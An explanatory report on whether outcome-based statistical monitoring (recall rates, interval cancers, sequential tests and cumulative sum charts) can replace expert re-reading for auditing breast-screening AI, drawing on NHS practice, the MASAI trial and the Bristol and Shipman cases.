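# Can Tracking Outcomes Replace Expert Review of Specialist AI?

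## What would outcome-based monitoring replace?

Specialist AI is software that does one expert task, such as reading mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen women without symptoms for cancer. A health service that uses such software has to keep checking whether it works, because patients, X-ray machines and the software itself all change. One way is case-level review, in which a skilled person examines the same case and judges whether the AI was right. The other is outcome-based monitoring, in which statisticians judge the AI by what later happens to the people it assessed, and nobody re-reads the images.

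Case-level review takes time from the same experts whose work the AI is supposed to take over. Outcome-based monitoring mostly uses records that hospitals and cancer registries already keep. The idea is therefore that outcome statistics could replace expert review, at least where the records are good. Breast screening is the natural place to test this because few areas of medicine record outcomes so thoroughly.

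### One mammogram, from image to follow-up

In England, the National Health Service (NHS), the public health system, invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. Under *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025), the official description of the process, a mammographer takes two images of each breast and two readers then assess them, which is called double reading. Some readers are radiologists and others are radiographers with advanced training. *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) lets services keep the second reader blind to the first reader's opinion, although the second reader may still learn it from the paperwork. If the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, in a step called arbitration. Some services also arbitrate when both readers want to recall the woman, to reduce needless recalls.

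Most women get a normal result within about two weeks and wait for their next invitation. The rest go to an assessment clinic, where staff take more images, examine the breast and, if they still have reason to, take a small tissue sample with a needle to examine under a microscope. The NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* calls this triple assessment. A cancer found this way is called a screen-detected cancer.

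An interval cancer is a breast cancer that doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. Each one triggers a review of the case. Under *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), at least two reviewers independently read the earlier mammogram and write down anything suspicious before they see the images taken at diagnosis. They then check whether anything they noted is in the same place as the cancer. They grade the original reading "unsatisfactory" only if all of them would have recalled the woman, which is rare. The guidance estimates that about 80% of interval cancers do not show on the earlier mammogram at all, 13% are so subtle that most readers would miss them, and 7% would have been caught by most readers.

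Each reader can also see yearly figures for their own recall rate (the share of screened people called back for further tests) and cancer detection rate (screen-detected cancers per 1,000 people screened), alongside the national average. A reader who recalls too many women is expected to review their false alarms for patterns. So the NHS already audits its human readers through both expert review and outcome statistics, and it already uses outcomes to choose many of the images that experts re-examine.

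### The measures, in 10,000 women

The table gives a rough picture of what happens to 10,000 women in such a programme.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 30 | 9,570 | 9,600 |
| All women | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

The 90 screen-detected and 30 interval cancers come from the interval cancer guidance, which gives rates of about 9 and 3 per 1,000 women. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives the same detection rate, with 19,291 cancers found among 2.15 million women in 2024/25. The 400 recalls come from the 4.0% recall rate that Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured across five NHS services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. For simplicity, the table places every interval cancer among women who were not recalled, although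 a few arise in women who were recalled, assessed and cleared.

Of the 400 recalls, 90 turn out to be cancer, so the positive predictive value of a recall is 22.5%. The service knows this figure as soon as the clinics have finished their work. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom screening flags, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. It depends on the 30 interval cancers, which take up to three years to appear. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom screening clears, here 9,570 out of 9,880, or 96.9%. It also depends on follow-up, but 30 women among nearly 10,000 barely change it, so an early estimate will be close.

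All of these numbers depend on the reference standard, the evidence that counts as the truth about a case. In the table, it is a biopsy for some women and three years without a diagnosis for most of the others. A different standard gives different numbers for the same readings. Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening round as missed, which adds about 68 cases per 10,000 women. Adding those cases to the table lowers sensitivity from 75% to 48%. The AI in their study had a sensitivity of 54% by this standard and 91% when only screen-detected cancers counted. When comparing the advertised sensitivity of two AI products, the first thing to check is therefore which reference standard each one used.

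### Where AI can enter

Mammography AI gives each examination a score and flags it if the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the operating point. Kelly and colleagues list three uses for the AI in a double-reading programme: supporting the human readers, replacing one of them, or sorting examinations beforehand (triage) so that some get more human attention than others. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a systematic review of thirteen publications, also counts as triage the case where no human reads the examination. The AI is then reading alone, and an audit should treat that case separately.

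When the AI only marks suspicious areas on the image, the reader still makes the decision, and later outcomes reflect their combined performance. When the AI replaces the second reader, each of its opinions can be compared with a human opinion on the same mammogram, and arbitrators review the disagreements. Ordinary work therefore provides some case-level review, but nobody looks again when the human and the AI agree, even if both are wrong. The prospective GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), included more checking. Two humans read every mammogram as usual, and two or three senior readers then examined those that only the AI had flagged.

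When AI is used for triage, some examinations get fewer human readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) summarises MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which one reader assessed examinations with low or intermediate AI scores and two assessed those with high scores. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian scheme that would go further, with radiologists reading only the examinations that the AI scored as high-risk. On 30,724 past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. The researchers could count those missed cancers only because the programme's own screening had already found them. In a live programme, women with such cancers would receive a normal result, and the service would learn of the cancers as interval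 cancers or at the next screening round, unless someone re-read a share of the examinations the AI had cleared.

In the UK's EDITH trial, at least one human expert will still look at every image, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry. The trial plans to include 660,000 women and compares ordinary double reading with AI as the second reader and with AI triage. One of its stated objectives is a method of post-market surveillance for a national rollout. Post-market surveillance means collecting and analysing safety and performance data once a product is in use. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, finds good support for AI as a second reader but none yet for AI as an autonomous replacement.

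### Why the question arises

Double reading requires a lot of staff. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32% and forecasts that it will reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. It also forecasts that more than a fifth of consultants will retire by then. Three-quarters of radiology departments use AI, but only one in five report that it has reduced their workload.

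That could change quickly in screening, where the task is narrow and the volume is enormous. Kelly and colleagues, a team from Google and several NHS hospitals and universities, tested Google's own system on the mammograms of 115,973 women and followed their records for 39 months. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Per 10,000 women, that means about 18 more cancers flagged, including some that doctors diagnosed only later, and about 100 more recalls. With the AI as second reader, the number of human readings needed before arbitration would fall by 46%, while arbitration readings would rise by 60% from a much lower base.

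Fewer readings also means less practice. Under the image-reading guidance, each reader should read at least 5,000 cases a year, 4,000 of them from screening. England's 2.15 million screened women account for 4.3 million readings, enough for at most about 1,075 people to meet the screening minimum. With 46% fewer readings, that maximum falls to about 575. Training is already under strain, and 83% of clinical directors in the Royal College of Radiologists census were concerned about the effect of staff shortages on it. There is some evidence on whether people who read less also read worse. Either way, a programme that relies on AI will probably have fewer people able to check it, and the AI may outperform each of them.

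### Three proposals under one name

Someone who wants outcomes to take over from expert review may mean any of three things.

The most radical option is full replacement, in which nobody re-reads the AI's cases. Statisticians monitor the recall rate, the detection rate, interval cancers and any other measures available in the records. If the figures worsen, the service changes the operating point, withdraws the software or buys another product.

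A milder proposal is triggered review, in which experts review the AI's work only when a tracked rate moves out of its usual range or a woman the AI cleared is later diagnosed with cancer. The NHS now handles interval cancers in a similar way.

Another option is parallel review, in which experts continually re-read a sample of the AI's cases alongside outcome tracking, regardless of the outcome figures.

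These proposals make very different demands on the workforce. Only full replacement would let a country stop training people to audit mammogram readings. Triggered review needs experts who stay skilled at a task they seldom perform, which is hard to reconcile with a 5,000-case minimum. Parallel review gives its experts steady practice but needs few of them. A 2% sample of England's yearly mammograms would be 43,000 examinations, enough to keep about ten people at the screening minimum if one person re-read each examination. The proposals also differ in how much they rely on outcome data. If a fault takes three years to show in the statistics, triggered review starts three years late, whereas a reviewer working through a sample might find it in the first month.

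### The case for full replacement

Breast screening aims "to reduce mortality from breast cancer", according to the pathway requirements. Patients care whether they have cancer, whether someone finds it in time and whether they go through an unnecessary biopsy. An expert's opinion that the AI read an image correctly is a prediction about those outcomes. The biopsy result or later diagnosis shows whether that prediction was right, so it seems odd to prefer the expert's opinion once the result is available.

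Expert review also can't credit an AI for detecting what the reviewer misses. Suppose the AI flags a faint area in a woman's left breast, a reviewer sees nothing there and marks the flag as a false alarm, and eighteen months later doctors diagnose a cancer at that spot. The review has recorded a correct detection as a mistake. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration* (2026) reports something similar in a controlled setting. The study used 50,000 women from two NHS centres whose later histories were known, and 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were diagnosed between screenings or at the next round. Scoring the AI by its agreement with those arbitrators would have counted its correct flags on these women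 as errors.

In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI flagged 6.5% of all women, so random flags would have caught about 6.5% of the future interval cancers, but the AI caught 25%. In 88% of those it pointed to the correct breast, and in 58% to the exact lesion. The 58% figure is hard to explain by chance, but it also means that in roughly four of ten "correct" flags the AI had not picked out the lesion that became the diagnosis. A plain count of outcomes would give it full credit for those too. A service that wants to use outcomes this way must at least store the AI's original opinion separately from the final decision. Otherwise, a cancer that the AI flagged and the arbitrators dismissed will be recorded as missed by everyone.

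The argument for tracking outcomes is strongest where there is no human opinion to compare the AI with. *Researchers: Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Help Predict Future Breast Cancer* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a study of AI scores that estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her screening mammograms. Over the years, the scores changed differently in women who later developed cancer than in women who did not. A radiologist can't tell from a mammogram whether a risk of, say, 3% is correct. The only way to check is to follow a large group of women with that score and count how many get cancer.

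## What was learned from judging doctors by their results?

In the 1910s Ernest Codman, a surgeon in Boston, urged hospitals to follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if it had not, to find out why. He called this the "end result" idea. It combined outcome statistics with expert review, because a bad result prompted a closer look at the case. In 1966 Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied the quality of health care, sorted what an auditor can measure into structure (staff, buildings and equipment), process (what staff do for patients) and outcome (how patients fare afterwards). Tinmouth, in *Unpacking quality indicators*, calls this division "now paradigmatic". In Donabedian's terms, re-reading an AI's mammograms measures process and counting interval cancers measures outcome.

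### Death rates and treatment records

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated which kind of measure reveals poor care sooner. They chose heart attacks because large trials had shown that aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors reduce deaths. From the trial results, they estimated that 30% of heart attack patients would die in a hospital that used none of these drugs, and about 14% in a hospital that gave them to every suitable patient. In a typical district hospital with 450 such patients a year, the difference is 74 deaths.

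They then imagined two hospitals, A and B, with the same kinds of patients, the same definition of a heart attack and 450 admissions a year each. Hospital A gives none of the treatments, and 30% of its patients die. Hospital B gives them to some patients and has fewer deaths. The table shows how much data an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in death rates at the usual 5% significance level.

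| Deaths at A | Deaths at B | Time needed, comparing deaths | Time needed, comparing treatment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 1 year | under 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |
| 30% | 25% | 3 years | about 3 weeks (27 patients per hospital) |
| 30% | 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

The middle row shows why there is a gap between the two methods. Hospital B has to use the treatments 31% of the time to cut its death rate from 30% to 25%. An auditor who reads treatment records is therefore looking for a difference of 31 percentage points, while one who counts deaths is looking for a difference of five, and many of the patients would have lived or died anyway. The number of patients needed is also inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a one-point difference takes about 25 times as many patients as detecting a five-point one. Even a one-point difference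 matters, since it means one life for every 100 patients.

Some differences in care are large enough to see in simple counts, but few faults in a modern service are as large as the one Ignaz Semmelweis corrected at a Vienna maternity ward in the 1840s. After he introduced strict handwashing there, deaths from childbed fever fell from 18% to under 2%, according to a history of patient safety statistics in Amstat News (2026).

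Mant and Hicks's assumptions mostly favour the death rate. Real hospitals differ in their patients and record-keeping, and only about 11% of untreated patients died in the drug trials. At that rate, full treatment would save five lives per 100 patients instead of 16. But Mant and Hicks counted only care that trials had proved to matter, so a clumsy cardiac arrest team would raise the death rate without affecting the drug records. In *Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial in the same journal issue, Davies and Crombie (1995) add that process measures are useful only where good research supports the process, and that much of health care lacks such research.

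That condition makes it harder to use these figures to argue for re-reading mammograms. Records show whether a patient received aspirin, and its benefit is known, but whether a faint patch on a mammogram deserved a recall is a matter of opinion. Expert review should still need fewer cases than outcome statistics to find many faults, but the difference is probably smaller than the table shows.

### Scoring each patient in turn

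Mant and Hicks compared totals at the end of a fixed period. An auditor would rather check after every patient and stop as soon as something looks wrong. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every patient will eventually produce a "significant" result by chance, even if the surgeon's performance is normal. Statisticians solved this problem for weapons production lines during the Second World War, and medicine later borrowed their methods.

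The sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations of the results so far. Either patients are dying at the expected rate, or they are dying at a specific higher rate that the auditor chose beforehand. Auditors often choose double the expected odds of death. A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, and doubling them gives 2 to 9, a risk of about 18%.

Each patient needs their own expected risk, estimated before the operation from age, illness and type of surgery. As Woodall explains in a review of such charts, it is unreasonable to assume that heart surgery patients of very different ages and health have the same chance of survival. If the patient with a 10% risk dies, that result is 1.82 times as likely under the worse explanation (18.2% divided by 10%). If the patient survives, it is 0.91 times as likely. The auditor takes the logarithm of this ratio and adds it to a running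 total. With logarithms to base 2, one point means that the evidence for the worse explanation has doubled. For a patient with expected risk *p*, the scores are:

- death: 1 − log₂(1 + *p*)
- survival: −log₂(1 + *p*)

The auditor also chooses two limits, one for raising an alarm and one for giving the all-clear, and waits for the next patient while the results are between them. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011) accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling of the odds. These rates put the alarm at +4.17, where the results are 18 times as likely under doubled odds as under normal odds, and the all-clear at −3.25, where they are 9.5 times as likely under normal odds.

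Here are six invented patients. The last column is for the cumulative sum chart, a close relative of the test.

| Patient | Expected risk | Result | Score | Running total | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | survived | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | died | +0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 20% | survived | −0.26 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 10% | died | +0.86 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 30% | died | +0.62 | 2.01 | 2.15 |
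| 6 | 2% | survived | −0.03 | 1.98 | 2.12 |

Three of the six patients died, although their risks add up to only 0.77 expected deaths. The total of 1.98 means these results are only about four times as likely with doubled odds of death as with the expected odds, and the alarm requires a ratio of 18. Three more deaths in a row among patients at 10% risk would set it off, while an all-clear would take 39 survivors in a row at the same risk.

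The cumulative sum chart uses the same scores but never lets the total fall below zero. Without that floor, a surgeon with a long good record could build up a large negative total, which a later decline would have to cancel before anyone noticed. With the floor, the chart can never conclude that a surgeon's results are acceptable. It runs for as long as the surgeon operates and will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designers set the alarm limit based on the average wait for a false alarm, known as the average run length.

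With either method, fewer false alarms mean slower detection. Suppose every patient has an expected 10% risk of death, but the actual odds of death have doubled. By the standard approximation, the test above takes about 77 patients on average to reach a decision, and 14 of them die. Reducing the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% moves the alarm limit to 6.49 and raises the average to about 124 patients, of whom 23 die.

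Matheny and colleagues ran the test on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, restarting it each year. It raised six alarms. Five matched the only five times the state's yearly analysis had found a hospital's death rate too high, and the sixth was a false alarm by that standard. The first public notice about the hospital the state flagged most often came at least two years after the operations, so a running test could have warned that hospital much sooner. But the state's analysis used the same deaths, so the match shows only that a quick statistical method can reproduce the findings of a slow one. It doesn't show whether the surgery at those hospitals was poor.

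### How many deaths an alarm takes

Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns studied 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London for *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998). They calculated that to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled death rate, an auditor needs enough operations to expect 16 deaths at the normal rate. If 10% of patients normally die, that is 160 operations. At the doubled rate, about 32 of those patients would die, 16 more than usual. The number of operations needed depends on the normal death rate, so a unit that normally loses 2% of its patients would need 800.

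Poloniecki and colleagues then compared each run of operations with 16 expected deaths against all earlier operations. The death rate crossed the alarm limit twice in under four years. The first time, 27 patients had died in 313 operations, but 86 operations later the chart was back within even the narrower 5% limits. A comparison of whole years found no significant change. Both alarms may have been bad luck, but the researchers still recommend a formal inquiry whenever a hospital crosses the limit.

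The same hospital suspended its heart transplants in September 2000 because of concern about deaths. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) later applied seven tests to all 371 transplants in the programme, with an assumed national death rate of 15%. Six of the tests raised an alarm about high mortality at some point, the earliest at the 16th operation and the latest at the 230th. The seventh detected only an improvement. At the end of the programme, three of the seven tests indicated too many deaths. Over a series of that length, a hospital with a steady 15% death rate would have had a 0.2% to 28% chance of a false alarm, depending on the test.

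If people choose a test because they have already seen bad results, nobody can calculate how likely a false alarm was. A health service that buys an AI product should therefore set the outcome, the comparison and the alarm limit before using the software on its first patient. Otherwise the vendor and the hospital can each find a respectable test that supports their side.

### Bristol and Shipman

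Two British scandals brought these methods to wide attention. In one, babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In the other, Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP), murdered his patients, mostly older women, usually by injecting them with diamorphine. The public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims.

In Bristol, the heart surgery unit's report for 1988 gave a death rate of 37.9% for operations on children under one, when the latest national figure was 22%, according to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there who had seen the work first-hand, took his concerns to a professor of anaesthesia in autumn 1989. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the sequential test to the operations on these children from 1984 to 1995. With reasonable limits,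 the test could have raised an alarm after publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, which supplied the national death rates for comparison. That would have been later than Bolsin's warning but still useful, because the operations went on for years afterwards.

For Shipman, the same study put the alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom he was compared with. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes the earlier alarm, which would have come at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. Even then, he had already killed 64 confirmed victims. The early alarm was only a theoretical possibility, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual GPs at the time.

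The inquiry commissioned a study of whether such monitoring could work for all GPs. In data on 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999, yearly death rates varied more than 30-fold, even after adjustment for patients' ages. Twelve GPs, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit at some point. Investigators found that the other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs, so at the same rate a national system would have flagged around 320 over seven years, nearly all of them innocent. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) used another limit and flagged 33 of the 1,009.

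A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, estimates that this chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. It adds that the alarm alone would not have shown that he was a murderer. Someone would have had to investigate the deaths and rule out ordinary explanations. Spiegelhalter and Best likewise recommend the charts only as a "screening tool" to direct further investigation.

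England now uses a cumulative sum chart in this way for maternity care. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced that every maternity service in the country would get it. The chart tests for a doubling of the national rate of stillbirths at term and deaths of term babies within 28 days, which poor care during labour often causes. According to NHS England's technical note, *Annex 4*, the lower alarm limit has an average run length of 20 and the higher one 100. NHS England presents these as 95% and 99% confidence that an alert is not due to chance. Those figures are too generous, because a run length describes how often a normal unit raises a false alarm, and the chance that a given alert is real also depends on how many units have a problem.

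When a unit crosses a limit, its senior staff must complete a safety check within eight working days. Investigations of individual cases continue whether or not there is an alert, according to NHS England's *Annex 5*. Recent events at the East Kent hospitals show why. Thirteen full-term stillbirths within a year triggered a national alert, according to the news report *Multiple stillbirths at troubled hospital trust*, and the trust commissioned an independent review. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026) reports that the reviewers concluded eight babies might have survived with better care. The reviewers also found problems that a count of deaths could not show, including poor management of high-risk pregnancies, missed concerns about babies' growth and poor use of interpreters.

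### From doctors to software

AI monitoring needs investigators too. When doctors' results were monitored, there were always other doctors who could investigate, so an alarm could lead to a competent inquiry within days. If interval cancers rise after a hospital installs a mammography AI, somebody has to look at the earlier images to find out whether the software missed visible cancers. A country that has stopped training readers would have nobody to do this. It could still switch the software off, but judging by the GPs' record, the software would often not be at fault.

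The shortage of data is much less serious for AI. A surgeon may take years to accumulate 16 expected deaths, but one AI product can read scans for dozens of hospitals, and auditors can pool the results. Detecting the one-point difference would take 73 years with Mant and Hicks's two hospitals, but one year with 73 hospitals on each side of the comparison. In breast screening, with about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, roughly 5,300 women would produce 16 expected cases, and England screens about that many in a day. Detecting smaller faults takes far more women, and pooling does not shorten the wait for the cancers to appear.

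Pooling works only for faults that the sites share. If the AI fails on images from one manufacturer's X-ray machine, and one hospital in fifty uses that machine, results from the other forty-nine will dilute the signal. An auditor therefore also needs a separate chart for each hospital, and those charts, like a surgeon's, contain few cases. A surgeon's skill usually changes gradually, but a software update can change an AI's behavior overnight, and results from the old version are then poor evidence about the new one. The date of the update is known, however, which makes a before-and-after comparison easier to plan.

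A fault shared by every site is also harder to see because no site stands out from the others. Shipman stood out because other GPs were not killing their patients. In the maternity system, the expected number of deaths comes from the national rate over the previous three years. A problem that affected every unit equally would gradually raise that rate, and after a while no unit would look unusual. Similarly, if all of England's screening services used one AI product, a fault that affected them equally would not show up when auditors compared them only with one another. Auditors would need an outside benchmark, such as services that use human readers or a different product, or rates from before the AI was introduced. Old rates are a poor guide if the patients or the equipment have changed since.

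A shared fault can also do more harm than a failing surgeon before anyone acts, because the surgeon endangers only their own patients. If one product read all of England's screening scans and a fault doubled the interval cancer rate from 3 to 6 per 1,000, each year of screening before anyone acted would add about 6,450 interval cancers.

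## Which outcomes can be tracked, and how soon do they arrive?

A breast screening service knows within days how many women its AI has flagged, but it can take three years to find out how many cancers the AI missed. The service calls flagged women back and tests them, so it soon learns which flags were false alarms. It usually finds out about a missed cancer only when the woman notices a symptom or attends her next screening. The table lists the main measures in order of arrival.

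| Measure | Typical delay | Errors it can show | Errors it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | days | far too many or too few flags | flags on the wrong women |
| Positive predictive value | weeks to months | false alarms | missed cancers |
| Cancer detection rate | months | a large drop in the cancers found | small numbers of missed cancers, treatment of harmless ones |
| Interval cancers | two or three years, plus registration | missed cancers that soon cause symptoms | false alarms, slow-growing missed cancers |
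| Number and stage of cancers at the next screening | two or three years, plus tests | slow-growing missed cancers | whether earlier treatment would have helped |
| Deaths from breast cancer | many years | a failure to save lives | which reading, software version or treatment was at fault |

### The first few months

The earliest figures describe what the software did, before anyone knows whether it was right. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the AI scored examinations from 1 to 10, and its calibration was meant to give each score to about a tenth of them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of examinations received a 10 and 0.7% received no score. A service could check such figures every evening and would soon notice a crash or a badly chosen operating point.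 The recall rate is available within days.

Both figures can stay the same even if the AI starts to flag healthy women in place of women with cancer. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the service recalled 400, of whom 90 had cancer. If a faulty update meant that only 45 of the 400 had cancer, the recall rate would still be 4%. The positive predictive value would fall from 22.5% to about 11% and the detection rate from 9 to 4.5 per 1,000, but nobody could see this until the clinics had tested the women. In Germany, staff usually complete the records of women without cancer within two weeks, while the final record of a cancer can take several months. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, therefore allowed at least 200 days after each screening for the records to be completed.

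An AI can have a high positive predictive value and still miss cancers. If it flagged only the 50 most obvious cancers among those 10,000 women, it would score 100% and miss the other 70. The detection rate would reveal such a large fault, because it would be 5 per 1,000 instead of 9. It is much less useful for detecting a small fault, because nobody knows how many cancers there were to find. A fall from 9 to 8.5 per 1,000 could mean that the AI missed more cancers, or that fewer women had cancer that year.

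Auditors therefore have to read the figures together, and those that arrive early can make performance look better than it is. In *Flemish breast cancer screening programme*, Goossens, De Brabander and colleagues (2019) analysed 15 years of screening in Flanders, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Between 2007 and 2014, the recall rate fell from 3.9% to 2.6% while the detection rate held steady at about 5.5 per 1,000, so the positive predictive value rose from 14.0% to 21.5%. On those figures, the radiologists were raising fewer false alarms without detecting fewer cancers. But the interval cancer rate was at its lowest in 2007, at 2.6 per 1,000, and was 3.0 in 2014. Goossens and colleagues found no significant trend among women who attended regularly, but still recommended that radiologists review the interval cancers to learn whether Flemish readers were missing more cancers than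 readers in other countries.

### Waiting for interval cancers

Interval cancers are the first outcome that directly counts cancers screening failed to find. They are an imperfect count of reading errors, since the NHS estimates that about 80% do not show on the earlier mammogram. Some also follow a correct reading. Among women screened in Flanders in 2014, radiologists had recalled the woman in 9.6% of interval cancer cases, but follow-up tests had failed to find the cancer. If an AI had flagged those women, a simple count of interval cancers would record its correct flags as misses.

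Countries also define interval cancers differently. Flanders counts a cancer as an interval cancer if doctors diagnose it more than three months after the first follow-up tests, whereas Germany treats any cancer found within 24 months of a positive screening as screen-detected. Sensitivity was 65.1% in Flanders in 2014, and Goossens and colleagues quote 78.2% for Germany. Using the German definition raises the Flemish figure to about 68%, so the definition explains only a small part of the gap.

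Following up a whole year's group of women takes longer than following up any one of them. Suppose a service screens 100,000 women a year with an AI and invites each woman every two years. The last woman in the first year's group completes her follow-up at the end of the third year, by which time the service has carried out 300,000 screenings. An AI that was faulty from the start would have assessed all of them. With England's three-year interval, the number would be 400,000. Allowing another six months for the registry to receive the last cases, as MASAI did, brings it to 450,000.

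A service can start checking its results before the full count is in. Of the interval cancers among women screened in Flanders in 2014, 37.1% appeared in the first year after screening and 62.9% in the second. The first-year share was fairly stable, between 33.8% and 43.3% for every group since 2002, so a service could compare its first-year cancers with those of earlier groups. The next table applies the 2014 timing to the 100,000 women, assuming 3 interval cancers per 1,000 and an even spread within each year of follow-up.

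| Time since the AI's introduction | Women screened so far | Interval cancers so far in the first year's group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100,000 | about 56 |
| 2 years | 200,000 | about 206 |
| 3 years | 300,000 | 300 |

After two years, more than two-thirds of the first group's interval cancers have appeared. The earliest may be the most useful to an auditor, because a cancer that causes symptoms a few months after screening was probably already present at screening. Whether 56 or 206 expected cases are enough to reveal a fault depends on how large the fault is.

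Data on interval cancers reach auditors some time after doctors diagnose the cancers. When Goossens and colleagues published in October 2019, they had complete interval cancer figures only for women screened up to 2014, although the two-year follow-up of the 2015 group had ended almost two years earlier. Kelly and colleagues found that local NHS screening databases can lack some interval cancers, and they had to add known cases to match the rates in the national system. A service that wants to use outcomes as an early warning would first have to speed up its record-keeping.

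The software may also change before the outcomes are known. Eisemann and colleagues studied a German product for about 20 months, during which it had ten updates, with three changes to its AI models. By the time all the interval cancers among the first women screened were known, the results would have applied to a version that nobody used any more.

### Later cancers and deaths

Some missed cancers grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. They may be found at that screening at a later stage, meaning they have grown larger or spread further. Doctors know the stage of a screen-detected cancer within months, but a low average stage can just mean that screening found many small cancers. A better measure is how many women in the whole group develop advanced cancer. Counting them requires data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and the results of the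 next screening round.

Screening exists to prevent deaths. Goossens and colleagues note that an effect on deaths takes many years to appear, but that quicker indicators cannot replace an analysis of deaths. Treatment will also have changed in those years, so a fall in deaths might have little to do with the AI.

Survival time after diagnosis is quicker to measure but can mislead. Suppose a woman will die of cancer at 68 whether AI detects it at 60 or symptoms reveal it at 63. Her recorded survival is eight years with AI and five without, although she lives no longer. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* finds no direct evidence so far that AI in screening makes a difference even to survival.

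### MASAI: the same women, from recall to interval cancer

MASAI shows how well the early figures predicted the later ones, because the researchers followed the same women throughout. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Most were between 40 and 74 and attended every 18 to 24 months. The analysis covers 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group.

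In the AI group, one radiologist read each examination scored from 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For the higher scores, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on these marks only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of those women. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 needed for double reading.

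Hernström and colleagues published the recall and detection results in February 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the interval cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman was screened.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
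|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Screen-detected cancers per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that this difference was not yet statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew as the radiologists got used to the AI and trusted it more. If so, a service's figures from the first few months may not predict its later performance well, even if the software stays the same.

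The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to many more interval cancers than double reading. The researchers decided in advance that a 20% increase would be too much, and they recruited about 100,000 women to rule it out. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI narrowly passed. England has roughly 6,450 interval cancers a year, so an 18% increase would mean about 1,160 more.

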